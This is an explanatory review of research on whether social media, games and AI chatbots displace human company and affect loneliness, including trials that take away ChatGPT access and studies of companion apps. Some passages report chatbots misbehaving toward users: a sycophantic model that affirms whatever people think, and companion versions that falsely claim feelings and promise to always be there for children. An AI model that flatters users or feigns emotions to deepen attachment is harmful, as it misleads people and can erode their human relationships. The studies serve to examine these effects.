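Participants reported better mental health and well-being, and they did better on a computer test of attention. With both groups combined, the effects were 0.56 for mental health, 0.45 for well-being and 0.23 for attention. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.060 for Facebook because they are in different units. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes, rather than by the standard deviation of their scores. Scores taken two weeks apart tend to be similar, so changes vary less than scores do. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.8, the well-being effect of 0.45 would be about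 0.28 SD in the usual units.

People rated how they felt from 1 to 10 when texted, which allows a fairer comparison. During the first two weeks, the blocking group averaged 6.62 and those still waiting averaged 6.02, a difference of 0.33 SD, still more than five times the Facebook effect.

The article also highlights that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This is much less impressive than it sounds. In the waiting group, which had no block yet, 47% improved on well-being, 52% on mental health and 46% on attention over the same two weeks. If those changes were independent, 86% of people would have improved on at least one by chance. (The outcomes are probably related, which would make the true figure somewhat lower.)

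Expectations may explain part of the improvement. Participants knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83% were fairly or strongly motivated to cut down. After two weeks without maps or Instagram, they may also have wanted to believe the effort was worthwhile. Well-being improved by 0.50 among those who kept the block on long enough to count as compliant, only slightly more than the 0.45 for the whole sample. Either a partial break works nearly as well as a full one, or much of the benefit came from taking part in the study.

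Some evidence supports partial breaks. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a seven-day German trial in which some people gave up their phones and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups improved compared with people who carried on as usual, and four months later the improvement was larger and steadier among those who had only cut down. But the trial relied on participants' own estimates of their phone use, and they too knew which group they were in.

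People in a trial know when their phone has stopped working, so researchers can only limit the effect of their expectations. Castelo and colleagues included the attention test, where wishful thinking is less able to raise scores, and Allcott and colleagues had their control group deactivate for a week. The one-week control deals better with the effect of expectations on mood, and the trial that used it found a much smaller benefit. But the two trials also removed different things, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much of Castelo and colleagues' result is due to expectations.

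The mobile internet block is better evidence for displacement than the Facebook and Instagram trial. Participants reported spending more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature, and less time on television, online video and news. They also felt more socially connected (an effect of 0.29, in the same units as before) and slept slightly more. With every app gone from the phone, participants seem to have spent some of the freed time with other people. However, they only rated whether they had done more or less of each activity than usual, so the trial didn't measure how many extra minutes they spent with friends.

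### Quitting alone or together

Nearly all these trials measure what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays. If people use the product to reach each other, the measured effect can even be the opposite of what would happen if everyone left.

Suppose a group of friends arranges its evenings on Instagram and meets four times a month. One of them quits Instagram for a trial, misses an invitation and goes out three times that month. In the trial, Instagram would appear to complement meeting in person, adding one evening a month. But if the whole group quit, they might have more free time, plan by text message and meet six times a month, which would mean that Instagram had been displacing two evenings.

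A trial can also err in the opposite direction. Perhaps the friend who quits hears about the plans from her flatmate and, with less to scroll through, goes out five times. If everyone quit, nobody would organize anything and they would meet twice. The trial would then find that the app displaces meeting, although the group relies on it to organize. All these numbers are invented. The model of teenage social life as a tipping point assumes something like the first case.

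Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) came closer to measuring a collective effect in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD. Whole campuses gained access together, so this figure includes the effect of friends' use as well as a student's own. It is about 40% larger than the effect of individuals quitting in 2020, but friends' use may not explain the difference, because the early Facebook had no news feed and less than a hundredth as many users as in 2020, and the 2020 trial covered adults of all ages.

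Allcott and colleagues give a similar warning about their own estimates. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 increased by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and quitting Instagram had an effect about 17% as large on people of that age. This does not mean Instagram caused 17% of the increase, because a whole generation adopting an app over 15 years could have a much larger effect, or a smaller one, than one person leaving it for five weeks.

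To measure the collective effect directly, researchers would have to randomize schools, workplaces or towns instead of individuals. In *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, from the McCombs School of Business, Castelo's co-author Adrian Ward suggests that employers could offer workers a blocking app and perhaps put it to a vote. If a lottery decided which workplaces adopted the app, colleagues would be offline at the same time, though their friends elsewhere would not.

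### Friendship, marriage and births

Most of these studies were designed to measure mood. The main results of the console lotteries and the 2020 election trial included no direct measure of relationships. The 2018 Facebook trial recorded time with family and friends, and the mobile internet trial recorded in-person socializing and feelings of connection.

*Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth* is more directly about relationships. It asked school pupils and university students to avoid Instagram, Snapchat, similar platforms and short YouTube videos for two weeks, but let them keep WhatsApp, streaming services and online games. Keeping WhatsApp meant they could stop scrolling through feeds without losing touch with their friends. The study can't show whether online games displace friendship, because everyone could go on playing.

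A two-week trial is long enough for people to call old friends, but usually too short for them to fall in love, let alone marry. None of the trials measured births, and even the largest would have been far too small and short to detect an effect on them. Suppose 5,000 of the participants in the Facebook trial were women under 45. At the current American rate of 54 births a year per 1,000 women, they would conceive about 26 babies in five weeks, including seven in the group that stayed off Facebook. Even if quitting raised births by 10%, the difference would be less than one baby.

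## Experiments that give people AI chatbots or take them away

Researchers have tested AI chatbots as they tested games and social media, either by giving people access or by taking it away. Most have asked people to chat with one for a few minutes a day and measured changes in their loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI assistants away from people who used ChatGPT every day.

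### Relief after fifteen minutes

A short conversation with a chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after chatting with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 after chatting with a stranger, about 0.25 SD each. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, too few to show that a chatbot works as well as a stranger.

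In a second experiment, one group talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. The chatbot group became less lonely during every session, by about 0.20 SD on average. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. The gap between the control group and people who had just finished a chat was 4.2 points on both day 2 and day 5.

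If the relief had lasted overnight, chatbot users should have started each session less lonely than the control group. Their loneliness before sessions averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Chatbot users got the same brief relief each day, with no sign that it accumulated from day to day.

### A chatbot or another student

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) looked for a longer-lasting benefit among 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence about their day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger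 Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Students did report less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the other students' messages. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details, according to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026).

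The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, because the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

Sam didn't make the students lonelier, so a student who would otherwise text nobody loses nothing by texting a chatbot. But a student who texts a chatbot instead of a classmate misses the larger benefit of texting the classmate. The trial roughly estimates the size of that loss, but it can't show how often people replace classmates with chatbots, because the researchers decided whom each student would text.

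### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about friends, family and belonging. With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it is good evidence against a large effect within three weeks, but not against a small one.

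People in the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two, but not after three. At one week, the averages were 1.95 and 1.46 on a five-point scale. Participants were asked only whether they wanted someone to talk to, and a chatbot might have satisfied that wish. If Replika instead made them want to see other people, that would be some evidence that it complements human relationships.

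Four weeks after the trial ended, only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting with it, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing word games. This counts against the idea that companions are a superstimulus for people in general. But people who download Replika by choice may respond quite differently from those whom researchers pay to try it.

In the Replika group, people who wanted company at the start were more likely to see humanlike qualities in the chatbot. Those who saw such qualities reported larger effects on their relationships with friends and family, mostly for the better, but they didn't score significantly higher or lower than others on the social health questions.

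### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI reported a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused either change.

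Random assignment does allow a comparison between the versions. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice version ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were tiny, about 0.05 SD at most.

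Comparing people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time can also mislead, because the version affected how long they talked. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. If longer conversations make people lonelier, this comparison leaves out any harm a voice does by getting people to talk longer.

Fang and colleagues also compared people by how much time they chose to spend with ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socializing less, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This comparison isn't randomized. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT, so the pattern fits compensation as well as displacement. It also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, since the average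 use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

### Friendlier and more agreeable chatbots

Baerends varied the size and shape of his eggs to find out what gulls responded to. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) similarly varied a chatbot's friendliness in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that made the model seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest. Adding this "steering vector" while the model wrote made it friendlier, and subtracting it made it colder. They created five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (friendliest). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

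People responded best to a moderately friendly version (+0.5) and less well to the friendliest. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, and that models had been getting friendlier each year.

The appeal of friendliness also faded. People rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the friendly versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Sadness increased over the month, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

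Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed that pattern. They didn't find that friendliness affected loneliness, social connection or mental health. The estimates were 0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health, and the trial was large enough to make an effect much above 0.1 SD unlikely. However, people assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people assigned to politics.

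These results compare friendly chatbots with cold ones, so they don't show how a month with either compares with a month without AI. The researchers did compare their participants with 1,506 people who had chatted only once, but that comparison is weaker because they hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults either to use no chatbot or to discuss personal problems for three weeks with one of three chatbots: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one or one that challenged them. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent about as much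 time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked a problem over with the sycophantic version were more likely to feel they had discussed it enough (0.26 SD). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (0.18 SD). Displacement could start this way if someone who has discussed a row at work with a chatbot then doesn't bring it up at dinner. But three weeks of using the sycophantic version didn't measurably reduce time with others, and these comparisons are again between two kinds of chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

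### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had used it for at least a month. They asked 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. The one-day break meant that the control group also knew what the study was about, as in the large Facebook and Instagram trial. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied.

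The table gives the effects of the longer break in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.13 | No |
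| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

The fall in loneliness was barely significant (p = 0.028), with an implied 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible. The average increase in time spent socializing was not significant, although the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being, but their trial probably had too few participants to detect an improvement as small as the 0.06 SD that people got from giving up Facebook.

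The finding on work has a similar limit. The estimate and its p-value imply a confidence interval from about −0.20 to +0.11 SD. If people's daily working time had a standard deviation of four hours, the trial couldn't rule out a loss of 48 minutes a day or a gain of 26. Working hours also don't measure how much people got done. Someone without ChatGPT might work the same eight hours but finish fewer reports.

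More people dropped out of the one-day control group. By the final survey, 74% of them remained, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, perhaps because full compliance earned the 14-day group an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. If the extra people who left the control group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make the break look more helpful than it was. To explain the whole effect, by a rough calculation, their loneliness would have to have improved by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed, which is a big difference. The researchers also got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for dropouts.

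Participants' expectations are harder to rule out as an explanation, because participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and giving up AI for two weeks is a much bigger sacrifice to justify than giving it up for one day.

The 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group two weeks after the break ended. The estimated difference of 0.16 SD is larger than the one during the break, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the benefit grew. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use. If their use did return to normal, the lasting difference in loneliness may have come from habits or contacts they picked up again during the break. It may also partly reflect who replied, since only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey.

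### Asking a person instead

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The trial is therefore much better evidence about the effects of handing everyday tasks to AI than about the effects of AI companions.

Zhao and colleagues' main explanation is that people had been asking ChatGPT for help they would otherwise have sought from someone else. Without it, some asked a relative for a recipe or worked through ideas with coworkers. Someone who calls their mother to ask how long to roast a chicken may talk to her for half an hour, and they miss that conversation if they ask ChatGPT instead. This would be displacement even if the user never wanted ChatGPT as a friend.

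Participants' own accounts offer some support for this. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the 14-day group's answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed results. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI, while 18.8% mentioned seeking company in general and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer device distractions. So help-seeking may be only part of the explanation, although people might not think to mention every question they asked a colleague.

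The heaviest daily users did not benefit most from stopping, as they should have if AI displaced company mainly by taking up time. Stopping had a larger effect on loneliness among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which suggests that habits built up over months might matter more than minutes per day. But early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways.

### Did more socializing reduce loneliness?

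Abstaining from AI appeared to increase social contact and reduce loneliness, but the increase in contact may not have caused the drop in loneliness. Zhao and colleagues examined the link with an exploratory mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the break's effect on loneliness came through socializing. It multiplies the break's effect on socializing after one week by the relation between socializing at that point and loneliness at the end.

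For example, suppose the break increased socializing by 0.2 SD, and people who socialized 1 SD more ended up 0.125 SD less lonely. The indirect effect would be 0.2 × −0.125 = −0.025 SD. The 0.2 and 0.125 are invented, but −0.025 SD is the researchers' actual estimate for time spent socializing. Their estimate for satisfaction with social interactions was −0.054 SD. The first estimate is about a quarter of the total fall in loneliness and the second is about half, but they can't simply be added, because they come from separate models and people who socialize more may also enjoy it more.

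Only the first number in the multiplication comes from random assignment, because the researchers didn't choose who socialized more in the first week. People who already felt less lonely by then may have gone out more, or good news at work may have made people both less lonely and more sociable. The confidence interval for time spent socializing ran from −0.057 to −0.001, so even the statistical link is weak. To test the step properly, researchers would have to change people's social contact as well as their access to AI, for instance by arranging regular meetings for half of each group.

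### Why adding and removing can give different answers

Guingrich and Graziano found that giving people a companion chatbot had no effect on loneliness, while Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness when they took away people's AI, mainly ChatGPT. The trials differ too much for these results to contradict each other. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was also smaller and could easily have missed an effect of 0.10 SD.

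Adoption and removal trials could give different answers even when they test the same product and measure the same outcome. People who start using a chatbot for ten minutes a day may take that time from television, and they are unlikely to lose a friendship over it within three weeks. Established users may already have stopped asking colleagues for help or calling a friend in the evening, but an adoption trial would end before such changes happened. A removal trial can detect them only if people can reverse them quickly, which is easy when, for example, the colleague still sits at the next desk.

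It is much harder when someone has lost touch with their friends. Suppose a man with an AI companion gradually loses touch with his, and that his loneliness score would have stayed at 50 if he had never used one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Time | Loneliness (higher is lonelier) |
|---|---|
| Before he starts using the companion | 50 |
| After three weeks with it | 49 |
| After two years with it | 54 |
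| Two weeks after he gives it up | 56 |
| A year after he gives it up | 51 |

Two years of using a companion made the man in this example four points lonelier. Yet in a three-week adoption trial the companion would make him one point less lonely, and in a two-week removal trial giving it up would make him two points lonelier. Both results would count in the companion's favour. Two weeks isn't long enough for him to benefit from giving it up, because he has no one to call when it goes.

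Removal experiments can also overstate how much AI reduces contact with other people. People who give up a useful tool for two weeks may ask friends for help they would soon learn to manage without, and the novelty may make them more sociable than they would normally be without AI. Like the Facebook and Instagram trial, Zhao and colleagues' trial excluded anyone who wanted more than a set payment to stop, in this case $40 a week.

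### Established companion users and children

A trial that took companions away from people who use them for friendship or romance would test displacement more directly than one that took ChatGPT away from people who use it for work. It would also be harder to run ethically, because some participants might be distressed at losing the companion and have few people to turn to. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows a panel of Character.AI users for a year but does not assign their use.

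Experiments with children raise similar concerns, but researchers can study how children respond to chatbots without giving them a companion for weeks. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot claimed to care and promised always to be there. In the other, it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The children preferred the first more often than the second, and rated it higher for emotional closeness (3.62 versus 2.83 out of 5) and trust (3.95 versus 3.64).

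Children who preferred the caring version had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other version or liked both. This fits the idea that children turn to AI to compensate for poor relationships, since reading two short transcripts can't have damaged those relationships. But more than half the children had already used a companion app, which could have affected both their relationships and their preferences.

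## Surveys, panels and usage records of AI companion users

The longest of the chatbot trials lasted four weeks, and few of the trials' participants had sought out a companion themselves. Surveys and panels can reach people who chose to use a companion and have done so for a year or more. But these users were not randomly assigned companions, so they may have been lonelier than other people from the start.

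### How many people use AI companions

According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, 19% of American adults have chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. The survey covered nearly 3,000 people, with an oversample of 1,000 aged 18 to 30. The rates were 31% for young men, 23% for young women, 15% for older men and 10% for older women. Since people aged 18 to 30 make up only about a fifth of American adults, those rates imply a national figure nearer 15%. A figure of 19% would require almost half of all adults to be 30 or younger, so the researchers probably didn't weight the results to correct for the oversample. Correcting for it also lowers the share who used romantic chatbots for sexual purposes from 7% to about 5%.

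These figures include anyone who tried a romantic chatbot once out of curiosity. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Elon University survey behind the 27% figure for emotional or social involvement with AI, covered the past six months. Its broad definition of involvement includes using a chatbot "to amuse or entertain" oneself. Of the people it counts as companion users, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2.4% of adults who use the internet. The survey started from users of language models such as ChatGPT, so it may have missed some people who use only a dedicated romance app.

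The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* gives a much higher figure for young couples. In a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner, and another 20 to 30% had at least experimented with one. This is hard to reconcile with the Elon survey. Even if young adults were three times as likely as everyone else to use AI for romantic chat, the Elon figures would imply a rate of only about 5% for them. Differences in recruitment and wording could explain some of the gap, and according to Deseret News (2026), the report notes that the exact prevalence is hard to establish.

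*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Since only about 7% lacked such a friendship, at least about 26% of the sample, or nearly four in five companion users, had both a friend and an AI companion. Some of them may see their friends less than they used to, but few companion users can have replaced all their friends with a chatbot.

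| Survey | People | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | US adults | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% (about 15% after correction) |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven social or personal uses in six months | 27% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | Romantic chat in six months | 2.4% |
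| Wheatley Institute | US adults aged 18–30 with a partner | Regular use of a simulated romantic partner | 15% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

### Trying a companion and relying on one

AI companions displace time only if people use them heavily, and the Gallup figures limit how common that can be. Only 20% of the young people surveyed in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI for any purpose at least once a day, so at most 20% used a companion daily.

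Usage logs record what people type, but they count messages rather than people. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), which found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing.

A share of 1.9% is compatible with very different patterns of use. Suppose 100 people each send 50 messages a week, and 95 of those 5,000 messages are personal. Almost everyone might be sending one, which would worry few people, or two people might be sending nearly all of them and talking to ChatGPT about little else. Researchers would need the distribution across users to tell these cases apart. Even a small share of users can be a lot of people. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness,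 study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) mentions estimates that over a billion people now use generative AI. If 1% of them relied on it for company, that would be more than ten million people.

ChatGPT's logs don't cover Replika or Character.AI, but most social use of AI may happen on general-purpose assistants. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analyzed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes. When asked to name their companion, 75% named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 20% named a dedicated companion app.

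These users averaged 5.5 hours a week with their companions. Young American men averaged 3.8 hours a week of games in time diaries, but that figure includes men who never play. The standard deviation for companion use was 7.5 hours. Because hours can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that many people spent well under 5.5 hours a week and a few spent far more. Those few are the users whose evenings could plausibly be spent mostly with a companion.

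Most companion users still prefer people. In the Elon survey, 59% said they would rather talk to friends or family, 27% valued both similarly and 11% preferred AI. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. A preference for AI is somewhat more common among people who have tried romantic chatbots. Of these, 21% told Institute for Family Studies researchers that they preferred communicating with AI to communicating with a real person.

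### Are companion users lonelier?

Survey results differ on whether AI companion users are lonelier, partly because the surveys compare different people. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others, but cautioned that it couldn't tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, over half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes reported high loneliness, almost double the rate among men who didn't.

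Those results compare users with non-users. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes instead surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. This is consistent with compensation if loneliness leads people to try a companion but has little effect on how long they then spend on it. However, the analysis may also miss some displacement. If using companions causes people to lose friends, and having fewer friends makes them lonelier, then controlling for social network size leaves that harm out of the estimated effect of companion use.

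In other surveys, users are better off. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. An AI companion may well help someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, but a 75-year-old who has learned to chat with an AI may also be healthier than her neighbours, or have a grandson who visits and set it up for her. Among the Guangzhou users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, even after adjustment for how often they used it.

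How close users feel to a companion also seems only weakly related to how lonely they are. Sahandi and Banks sorted their users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as an object to those who had an intimate bond with it. Users in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups.

### A year on Character.AI

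In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and personas created by other users. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. By then, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who reported more intensive use of Character.AI in the first survey used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves a year later, even after adjustment for their initial levels of both. The researchers take this as a sign that use deepens with repetition.

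Other figures in the study fit less well. On a six-step scale of daily use, where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60, the average fell from 2.69 to 2.24. Agreement with the statement "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" fell from 4.03 to 2.84 out of 7. The first averages include people who later dropped out, and heavier users were more likely to drop out, so these falls don't prove that enthusiasm faded. Still, it is hard to argue from them that the typical user became more involved. The finding that companionship leads to heavier use held when people chose companionship as their main purpose, but not when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions.

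The paper's main claim is about well-being, which the researchers measured with six questions on life satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They propose that companions lower well-being by displacing time with other people, and they test this by multiplying two associations, as in Zhao and colleagues' mediation analysis. People who were 1 SD higher on intensity of use at follow-up were 0.17 SD lower on time spent with others in person. People who were 1 SD higher on time with others were 0.14 SD higher on well-being. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives an indirect link of about −0.02 SD. The table gives the results for all three measures of use.

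| Use at follow-up | Link to time with people (SD) | Link to well-being through that time (SD) | Remaining link to well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06* |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05* |
| Telling the chatbot personal things | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05* |

An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant. The others are significant but tiny. An effect of −0.02 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

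According to the abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly" explained the links between companion use and lower well-being. The table doesn't support this, because in-person interaction accounts for only a quarter to a third of each link. The remainder isn't statistically significant, but an estimate of −0.06 with a wide margin of error doesn't show that no link remains. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the remaining link for intensity was −0.11 and significant.

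### Which came first?

The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use. They know that heavy users saw fewer people, but not whether those users had seen more people a year earlier. Someone who has spent every evening alone since college would count towards the displacement result in the same way as someone who stopped going out because of a chatbot.

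The question about in-person contact also included classmates and coworkers. Suppose a woman loses her job two months before the second survey. She no longer has colleagues to talk to, she feels worse, and she has all day to use Character.AI. The model's estimate of the companion's effect would include part of her unhappiness, because the model adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long she had used the platform, but not for employment.

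The first survey allows one comparison in which use was measured before well-being. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later (−0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06), after adjusting for initial well-being and use at the end. There was also an indirect link of −0.03, because heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users at the end, and heavy users at the end had lower well-being. But use and well-being at the end were again measured at the same time.

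The researchers checked whether timing mattered by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. Chatbot use remained linked to lower well-being throughout, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to use in the first survey. Recent use may matter more than use a year ago, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy people were turning to chatbots at the time of the second survey.

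Dropout also makes the results less certain. Only 37% of participants returned for the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in initial intensity and 27% lower for each one in well-being. The second survey therefore underrepresents both the heaviest users, in whom displacement should be easiest to see, and the happiest people, whose answers might have shown that companions do no harm.

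Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to match. Such a model works best when it includes a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The strongest predictor of return was the number of Prolific tasks a person had completed. This variable may not meet that condition, because people who fill in hundreds of online surveys may also be at home more and see fewer people.

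### Loneliness measured every four months

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year, which made it easier to tell whether social chatbot use or loneliness came first. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26 to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. How often people did this didn't change significantly over the year, which is another reason to doubt that companion use generally deepens.

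Folk and Dunn found links in both directions when they measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. Compensation and displacement could therefore reinforce each other, as Peter and Valkenburg's Dutch panel suggested for pornography and sexual dissatisfaction.

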